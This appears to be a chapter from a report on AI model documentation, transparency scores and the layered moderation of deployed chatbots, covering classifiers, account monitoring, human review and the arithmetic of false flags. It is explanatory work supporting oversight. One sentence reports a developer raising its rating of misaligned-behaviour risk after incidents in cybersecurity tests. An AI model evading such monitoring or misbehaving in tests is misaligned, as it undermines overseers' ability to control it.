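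The third addition is the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It admitted some uncertainty and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Publishing such judgements lets readers dispute them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successor's card, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of the risks from autonomous AI.

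In this example, Anthropic gives much less detail about training data. It describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This description would answer few of the questions in a datasheet.

Other developers publish similar material. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also correct a card after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, lists changes made two days later, including to charts that had been labelled with the wrong model's name.

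### How disclosure is supposed to prevent harm

The case for documentation rests on a chain of five premises:

1. The developer knows about a risk.
2. The developer discloses it clearly.
3. Someone who could prevent the harm reads the disclosure.
4. That person is able to act on it.
5. The action prevents the harm.

All five steps must work for documentation to reduce harm. If each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

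Developers do not know about many of the risks. Gebru and colleagues concede that the creators of a dataset cannot foresee every use of it, and the uses of a model that will attempt almost any request are even harder to foresee. Developers can also test for the wrong thing. For example, a test for open racial prejudice would miss the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found.

A developer that knows about a risk may have reasons not to disclose it, since a frank document can help litigants and competitors. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes one developer who asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a model card is only as reliable as its writer. They doubted that standards could prevent misleading cards in the near term, and suggested outside audits and adversarial testing as further checks. Some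 laws now require disclosure, but they do not ensure that developers write clearly.

The next difficulty is getting the warning to the right person. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an experienced outside reader's review of the specimen card, concentrates on changes since earlier cards because new ones now come out so often. A helpdesk manager is unlikely to read more than a specialist does. Simpler documents do not entirely solve this. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which many non-technical staff who had a model's documentation could not correctly identify its basic purpose. The people a model harms may never see the card, and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than those people.

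There is some evidence that readers pay attention to model cards. *User Studies*, a survey by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, found that the section on bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the parts of a card that people look at first. But the survey had only eight respondents, most of them in technology or policy jobs. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. This suggests that cards influence which models people choose, but it doesn't show that people then use them more safely.

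Readers who notice a risk may still not know what to do about it. In an experiment that Winecoff and Bogen describe, 23 practitioners considered a scenario and a dataset, some with documentation for the data. Those with documentation were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting, though many of the others recognised the problems once the researcher pressed them. Both groups struggled to come up with a plan. In practice, employees may also lack the authority to delay a launch or pay for a different model.

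Finally, choosing a model for its good safety results may not prevent harm, because a business that then retrains the model for its own purposes can undo the safeguards. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some retrained models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic text. Even a careful model card can do harm if the business treats its test results as a guarantee.

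### Can writing the document change the model?

Defenders of documentation make a good argument that its most important reader may be the person writing it. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the process for the same reason. On a model card, a blank space for results by group may lead a developer to run an unplanned test, find a fault and correct it before release. This prevents the harm even if no outsider reads the card, and it may also remove the cause.

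After the toxicity classifier was released, users found that its first version had trouble with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the developers then reduced the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a routine model card might have revealed the problem earlier, which is plausible but speculative.

There is little direct evidence that documentation reduces harm. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and found that only eight came with empirical evidence to support their design or use. Most people who proposed a form had simply filled it in themselves for a real or imaginary system, and they were presumably more motivated than engineers working to a deadline. Winecoff and Bogen also found studies in which practitioners copied text from one project's documents into another's or left questions blank, and filling in a form that way doesn't lead anyone to run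 new tests.

### Why developers find it hard

Earlier studies mostly concluded that documentation was poor because developers lacked the time and reward for writing it, even though they knew what to write. Tang and colleagues found a more basic problem, which was that many developers in their study did not know what they could or should say. They interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had published generative AI models on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and examined documents from nine of them with permission. Most of the 17 adapted existing models, and only two worked on training large models from scratch.

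The developers were unsure what was worth including in a model card, and they chose which risks to document by convenience. One had tested a model for bias with a well-known set of face images because the test was easy to add to the code and other teams used it. He left out hallucinations (invented facts) because he rarely saw companies report them. Another considered bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document, although researchers have ways to measure both.

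Developers also doubted the tests they had. One developer of a story-writing model couldn't find a good benchmark for storytelling, so he ran the same prompt on each version and judged the results himself. Another didn't fully trust the public leaderboards but reported scores from them to give users a first impression.

Developers were also unsure what they were responsible for. A developer who retrains someone else's model may not know what went into it, and cannot see what later users will do with it. One interviewee acknowledged that his model might treat men and women differently, but felt no need to report this because the training data was public, and he supposed somebody else might be checking. Another said his team pasted a liability disclaimer into every model card. Each developer can find a reason to leave the warning to someone else, so the final deployer may receive none.

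The best risk sections depended on help from specialists. One developer's company had an ethics team that tried to provoke the model into offensive answers and helped write up the results. He said the risk section was the only one that the model's developers had not written. Another developer relied on his company's lawyers to suggest ways people might misuse a model, because he could only guess at these himself. A developer in a university group had no safety team. His colleagues chatted with their model to look for problems, but they could not measure how often it made things up, so they could offer only a general warning.

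Model cards vary in how specific their warnings are. One card states that the model may "contain stereotypes" and "make errors", with no measurements. A card from a better-supported team lists the prompts used to test for bias, gives accuracy figures by gender, race and age, and warns that the model will offer a medical diagnosis if asked. The second team could be this specific because it had people who knew how to run the tests. An unsupported developer who is asked for more detail still cannot report an error rate that nobody has measured.

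Even good documentation often got no response. The developer whose company had the ethics team said that people approved of the section on bias but "don't find it necessary". The interviewees had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably cared about it more than most developers, who may put in less effort. The study also covers only people who write documentation, so it cannot show whether deployers would have used better model cards.

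Tang and colleagues recommend that teams without specialists use ready-made tests, and that the organisations in the supply chain divide the documentation between them. The original developer would document the training data, whoever adapts the model would report how it performs at its new task, and the deployer would keep the list of suitable and unsuitable uses up to date. Each question would then go to the organisation best placed to answer it, provided all three agree to take part.

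## What published documentation discloses and leaves out

Tang and colleagues found that many developers did not know which risks to include in a model card. Larger studies of the cards suggest that most developers list no risks. The biggest companies write much longer documents with many test results, but often omit the details needed to check them.

### Risk warnings on Hugging Face

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied the largest collection of model cards. In July 2024 they downloaded every card on Hugging Face and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They used GPT-4o to list the separate risks in each section. On a sample of 50 cards, its output agreed with human annotations 90% of the time.

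| Stage | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards with any substance in that section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards with unique risk text (copies counted once) | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections in the model cards contained no substantive information. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the request for details in Hugging Face's template unanswered. Most of the other empty sections referred readers to another model's card.

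The 9,668 cards with some substance contained 37,401 mentions of risks, but only 2,863 different risks remained after Rao and colleagues merged the repeats. They suspect that many people who adapted an existing model repeated the original developer's warnings. Adapters have good reason to do this, but the copied warnings don't cover what the adaptation changed.

Many of the warnings were too vague to use, such as "makes mistakes", but others were specific. One developer warned of "biases toward anime female characters", and another said the model had trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Many developers also advised against relying on their models for medical or legal decisions.

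The share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% in a similar collection from October 2022 to 14%, and the average section had become shorter. The number of different risk texts had grown about eightfold, from 322 to 2,672, but the number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

### The risks developers name and the harms on record

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' 37,401 mentions with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which at the time listed 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents as of January 2025. They sorted all three sets of data into the same seven categories.

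| Category | Risks named by developers | Risks named by researchers | Harms recorded in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | about 40%, including the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | included in the row above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
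| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about biased or faulty output, which was reasonable because these two categories make up about half of the recorded harms. They rarely mentioned deliberate misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. In one incident, criminals used faked videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer of a text-to-video model warned that it "outputs realistic faces" but did not say that this could be used for fraud.

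The three columns count different things, and none of them measures how likely a harm is. The developers' column counts every copy of a warning, so each distinct risk appears about 13 times on average, and the text of a few popular models strongly affects the totals. The researchers' column counts entries in published frameworks. The last column comes from news reports, which cover sudden, visible events more than a gradual loss of jobs or skills. The 4% for social and economic harm therefore does not show that researchers worry about it too much, and Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' attention to it as forward-looking.

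The incidents and the cards also concern different systems. Hugging Face hosts downloadable models, mostly language models, whereas many incidents involve commercial products or fakes whose maker nobody has identified. One incident involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. The comparison therefore can't show that a harmful model's card omitted a warning about the harm the model caused. That would require tracing each incident to a particular model and reading its card as it stood at the time.

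The comparison shows which risks a reader would miss by relying on model cards for a list. The gap for malicious use is more than fivefold. GPT-4o sorted the risks and agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample of 50, so some percentages may be off by a few points, but errors of that size probably don't explain the gap.

### Which sections developers fill in

The 2022 collection comes from *What's documented in AI?*, which is still the most detailed study of the individual sections of model cards. Only 43% of the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

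| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Popular models had better model cards, but most of the top 100 still lacked a section on limitations. Developers who reported test results tended to give one score for the whole test set instead of the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues had recommended.

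Two tools for building models generated about 85% of the few environmental impact sections in model cards by estimating carbon emissions and adding them automatically. Developers may disclose more when a tool records the figure for them. Emissions are easier to record this way than bias, because someone has to decide how to test for bias.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked a smaller sample of 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found higher figures. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, though often superficially, while over 90% gave the model's architecture and computing requirements. The difference is probably due in large part to sampling, because this study deliberately chose a wide range of models, while the larger studies also included the site's abandoned experiments. Both kinds of study found that developers document how they built a model more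 thoroughly than how it might fail.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Hugging Face does not host the models behind many of the most popular chatbots, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers those models' developers. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which people build other products. The index's third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model.

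A company's score is the number of points it earns on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its use after release. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the energy it used for the final training run. A company that used a lot of energy still earns the point if it gives the figure, so the index measures openness rather than good conduct.

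Seven companies submitted their own answers, and the researchers compiled answers for the other six from public sources. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then correct or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
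| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney gave no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

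Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. They were most open about rules for users and advice for businesses that build on the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. They also point out that publishing tests of a model's abilities helps sell it, while publishing its risks may lead to lawsuits.

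The gaps in safety disclosure matter most for preventing harm. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed which risks they had considered, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well their safeguards worked. None published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

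The December 2025 edition is still the latest. It describes models such as o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced several times, so the scores may not reflect what these companies publish now.

### How much of the fall was real

The fall of 17 points overstates how much individual companies changed, because Wan and colleagues altered both the test and the list of companies in 2025. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were revisions, mergers or splits of old ones. Some indicators became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

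The change in the list of companies accounts for most of the fall. The four newcomers averaged under 22 points, while the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, submitted their own answers in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025. This probably lowered their scores, because a company can disclose information that outsiders cannot find. The seven that submitted answers both times fell by only about two points on average, a figure that combines large gains at IBM and Writer with large losses at Meta and OpenAI.

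Nobody can say exactly how much of the remaining fall comes from the harder questions, but some companies did withdraw information they used to give, which a stricter test can't explain. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. In the system card for GPT-4, it described how it detected misuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users, but its card for o3 contains much less about enforcement.

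In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They looked for tests of seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They found that reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining for bias and environmental impact.

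The team also examined 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. These covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour may be because the team accepted outside papers only if they had passed peer review, but included developers' blog posts and press releases. Outsiders can test a chatbot for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where the data came from or what the moderators earned.

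### Whether readers can check the safety claims

A company may publish a safety result without enough detail for anyone to judge it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks for this problem in three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It focuses on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

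For each test, the researchers checked the report against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard whose criteria include stating how many questions a test had, who graded the answers and how human experts scored. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report gave a sample question for any of the tests, fully explained how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind five of 19.

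The way a test is scored can change what its result means. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published the harder method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it. Still, anyone who relied on the report would have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability.

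Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which may have made Gemini look better by comparison.

All three researchers helped to write the standard, and their grades involved some judgement. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report would probably have done worse. The companies had not seen the standard when they wrote the reports, and a fair check of current practice would require grading newer ones. The study measured only whether readers had enough information, so a poorly documented safety claim may still be true.

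*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that readers cannot verify the claims in a system card without knowing where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned it. It also criticises most cards for describing the model but ignoring the security of the system around it, such as who can log in and what records the company keeps. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data only briefly, which would not meet the first objection.

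### Late and missing documents

A business deciding at launch whether to adopt a model can't use a system card that appears weeks later, however thorough it is. The transparency index gives a point to companies that test their models' risks before release and publish the results at release. Four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned it. The other nine may have tested too little, published too late or published nothing.

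Meta released a model card for Llama 4 in 2025 but no technical report, according to Wan and colleagues. Meta's report for Llama 2 had listed the kinds of content Meta wanted the model to avoid, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice, but the company did not publish a similar list for Llama 4. Reed and colleagues note that some companies had issued no report for their flagship models by spring 2025.

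The gaps are wider for image and video generators. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked the public documents for 14 widely used generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no model card. Among the systems that had one, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and abuse material. A company may have safeguards it has not documented, as the paper stresses, but a parent, school or regulator would have no way of knowing about them.

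More developers of language models now publish some documentation. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns model documentation into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine companies, including xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sixteen of the 28 are from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the site covers only a selection of models, so this doesn't prove that the other companies document fewer of theirs.

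### Does documentation change what people do?

The best-known experiment on users comes from *What's documented in AI?*. In November 2022 a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took some 40 minutes each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. The estimated effect is

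(change in downloads with new cards) − (change in downloads without new cards).

The researchers added the model cards in two batches. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, not visibly different from the 2.4% rise in the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second rose by 29%, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 47%, while the control group showed no clear change. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but they added the second only a week later, so its three-week measurement period also included the holiday. A cautious conclusion is that a good card may attract users to some models.

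The experiment measured downloads but did not track how people used the models afterwards, and more downloads do not mean less harm. A model card that works as a warning should deter some people by showing them that the model does not suit their purpose. If a clear, professional card attracts more users to a flawed model, it exposes more people to the flaw.

Winecoff and Bogen, at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, reviewed 21 empirical studies of documentation. The experiment with 23 practitioners is one of the more direct tests of how documentation affects readers. Practitioners who had documentation raised ethical problems more readily than those who did not. This is a change in behaviour, but preventing a harm would take several further steps.

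There is better evidence that outside pressure changes what developers disclose. When Stanford CRFM first asked companies to submit their own answers for its transparency index in 2024, they disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. Some also set up internal processes for answering. But companies can stop cooperating. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit answers fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

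Customers may have more influence. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has a reason to ask questions before buying. The sample is small, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39. But the pattern fits interviews by Reuel and colleagues, in which developers gave social impact reporting low priority unless it helped them win customers or comply with rules.

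A company can disclose more without changing its product. For example, 16 companies had promised the US government that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because Wan and colleagues had asked. These disclosures told the public more about the companies' security but did not by themselves make the weights harder to steal.

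## How a deployed chatbot is moderated

Content moderation acts on a model's conversations rather than documenting its faults. Many moderation methods come from social networks, where users write the posts and the company decides which to remove. A chatbot writes half of each conversation, so its company can change what it writes as well as delete it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that this control probably makes chatbot moderation more effective. It adds that companies have a strong motive to be careful, because the laws that shield social networks from liability for users' posts may not cover AI-generated text.

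This argument leaves out the disadvantage that a conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so other people cannot see it and report it as they can a public post. A user who asked for something harmful and got it has no reason to complain. There is also less time to act, since the user reads the answer within seconds. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that no human moderator takes part at that moment. Contract workers label disturbing text beforehand to train the automatic tools, and staff review flagged conversations afterwards.

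### One message and the layers it passes through

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a former colleague ruined his life and that he knows where she parks, then asks how to hurt her. OpenAI and Anthropic have described the layers of moderation that would apply to such a message. Other companies may have fewer layers.

The first layer is the usage policy, which sets out what people may use the product for. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break the rules may lose access. The policy defines what the other layers should detect, in this case planning violence, but it cannot detect anything by itself.

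When a user sends a message, a classifier scores it, sometimes together with earlier messages. If the score is high enough, the system can block the message, pass it to a slower, more careful model, or add instructions that steer the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of a user who seems to be trying to generate spam or malware, in which case the system can add instructions to Claude's hidden prompt. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering at all. Companies check uploaded images by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company reports every case it finds to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, and bans the account.

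If the message gets through, the model receives it along with the rest of the conversation and its hidden instructions. Developers train models to decline requests like this one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse to provide instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence for purposes such as education. A refusal is an answer the model generates, and it does not necessarily alert anyone at the company.

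Another classifier can then score the answer, which helps when a harmless-looking question leads to a harmful reply. The system can withhold the reply or cut it off. Dai and colleagues infer from earlier research that ChatGPT worked this way in 2025, showing an answer only if the model produced one and the moderation tool did not flag the exchange. Careful checking takes time, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company sometimes runs its slower checks in the background so that users don't have to wait. These checks may finish too late to stop the user from reading the answer, but the company can still act on the account.

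Account-level monitoring looks for patterns that no single message reveals. If the man asks about his colleague's daily routine one week and about weapons the next, each question might pass on its own. To find misuse such as cyberattacks, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses an account's summaries together. When monitoring finds a violation, the company may warn, restrict or ban the user. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced stepped penalties for people who look for child abuse material in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user sees a warning, loses the conversation and cannot use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

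Monitoring accounts is harder when another business runs the product, because the developer may not know which of that business's customers wrote a message. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* recommends that businesses pass on scrambled user IDs so that Anthropic can pinpoint violations, but does not require it.

At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged conversations along with the surrounding messages and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and banned users can appeal. A reviewer might notice from earlier messages that the man is writing a crime novel. But the reviewer sees only text and cannot ask the man's family whether he means it.

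The last step is telling someone outside the company. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. ChatGPT gives users who may harm themselves details of crisis services and, in the most serious cases, urges them to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert.

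OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many conversations these came from, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The figure therefore doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

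### How a developer builds a moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation classifier. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but developers still train classifiers on labelled examples in much the same way.

The team chose five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It added separate scores for three severe types: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The definitions also covered what to allow, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. Context remained a problem, because "I will kill you" counts as violence under these rules even though it may be harmless in a novel.

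**Labelling.** People then sorted example texts into the categories. Where the instructions were imprecise, they had to rely on their own judgement and labelled texts inconsistently, so the team held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions. Simple accuracy was a poor check on the labels because, if 999 texts in 1,000 are harmless, someone who labels everything harmless is 99.9% accurate. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten texts that people had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier rated as probably harmful.

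**Choosing hard cases.** Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled involved self-harm, so 2,000 random prompts would contain about one example. The team therefore used the classifier's scores to select texts for people to label, a technique called active learning. The team chose some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For categories that still had too few examples, the team generated some with GPT-3.

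The team also had to correct false associations. An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers added 69,000 artificial examples, some applying an insult to a group of people and others to an object, such as a "black blanket". They wanted to teach the classifier that neither the insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, much as it had with Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier in those languages.

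**Threshold.** The finished classifier gives each text eight scores between 0 and 1, and someone has to set the threshold, the score at which the system acts. If the man's message scores 0.62 for violence, a threshold of 0.5 flags it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes that outsiders can see the categories in OpenAI's current moderation tool, but not its thresholds.

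### Classifiers that read a written policy

A classifier trained on examples never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from the labels, so a developer who changes the rules has to train it again. In a newer approach, a language model receives the written policy together with each text it checks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the basic form of the input:

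instruction + policy + content

The model then estimates the probability that the content breaks the policy, and the system compares this with a threshold. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates the policy. Its score depends on how probable the model makes each answer:

score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42 and "No" a probability of 0.28, the score is 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6. This is above ShieldGemma's usual threshold of 0.5, so the tool flags the text. A long policy may require several questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested another such model on the rules of the social network Bluesky by asking it about each post ten times, once for each type of harm.

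OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, writes out its reasoning so that a developer can see how it reached a decision. OpenAI based it on an internal tool trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. A video game forum could give the model a policy on posts about cheating, then change the policy by editing a sentence.

OpenAI found that the older method, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slower and needs more computing power. OpenAI therefore uses both. On subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model then checks it against detailed rules. In some launches before October 2025, this reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*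 describes a similar arrangement, in which a first check that needs little computing power handles the vast majority of conversations.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that a model will not always follow a written policy, however clear it is. They worry that organisations will moderate this way because it looks easy, and they recommend testing how each change of wording affects the model's decisions. They also argue that language models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. They write mainly about online communities. A chatbot company can't have a person approve every block within seconds, but people can decide bans, appeals and police referrals, where a mistake harms the user more.

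### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures show how well a moderation tool works:

- Detection rate = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases
- False positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases
- Precision = harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a tool detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

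| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. The tool rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of prompts involved self-harm. If only that share of conversations were harmful, precision would fall to about 3.5%.

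A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations hides this problem, because about 99% of the same tool's flags would then be correct. Scores can mislead in the same way. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, explain that Jigsaw adjusted the scores of its toxicity classifier to a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm in such a dataset, it means a less than 1% chance where one text in 1,000 is harmful.

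If the tool in the example blocked every flagged conversation automatically, it would interrupt 11 harmless ones for each harmful one it stopped. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the block does. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, but closing that person's account could do a lot. The developer could raise the threshold for flagging. If this cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%, there would be 700 correct flags and 999 false ones, so precision would rise to 41%. But the tool would miss 300 harmful conversations instead of 100.

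Human review can correct false flags, but at three minutes each, 10,890 flags would take about 545 hours, of which reviewers would spend only 45 on harmful conversations. A second automatic check can reduce the load. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and cleared 95% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 855 correct flags and about 500 false ones, a precision of 63%. In practice it would probably clear fewer false flags, because a second tool is likely to misclassify many of the same conversations. The second check also cannot recover the 100 harmful conversations that the first one missed, so the first needs a high detection rate even if that means many false flags.

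Better classifiers can raise fewer false alarms without missing more abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new tool for detecting child abuse images. The company estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about the same number of abusive images, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. Newsroom America reports that results outside the company varied. At one firm, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, and neither firm gave the share of abusive images that the tool missed.

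### Filtering compared with retraining

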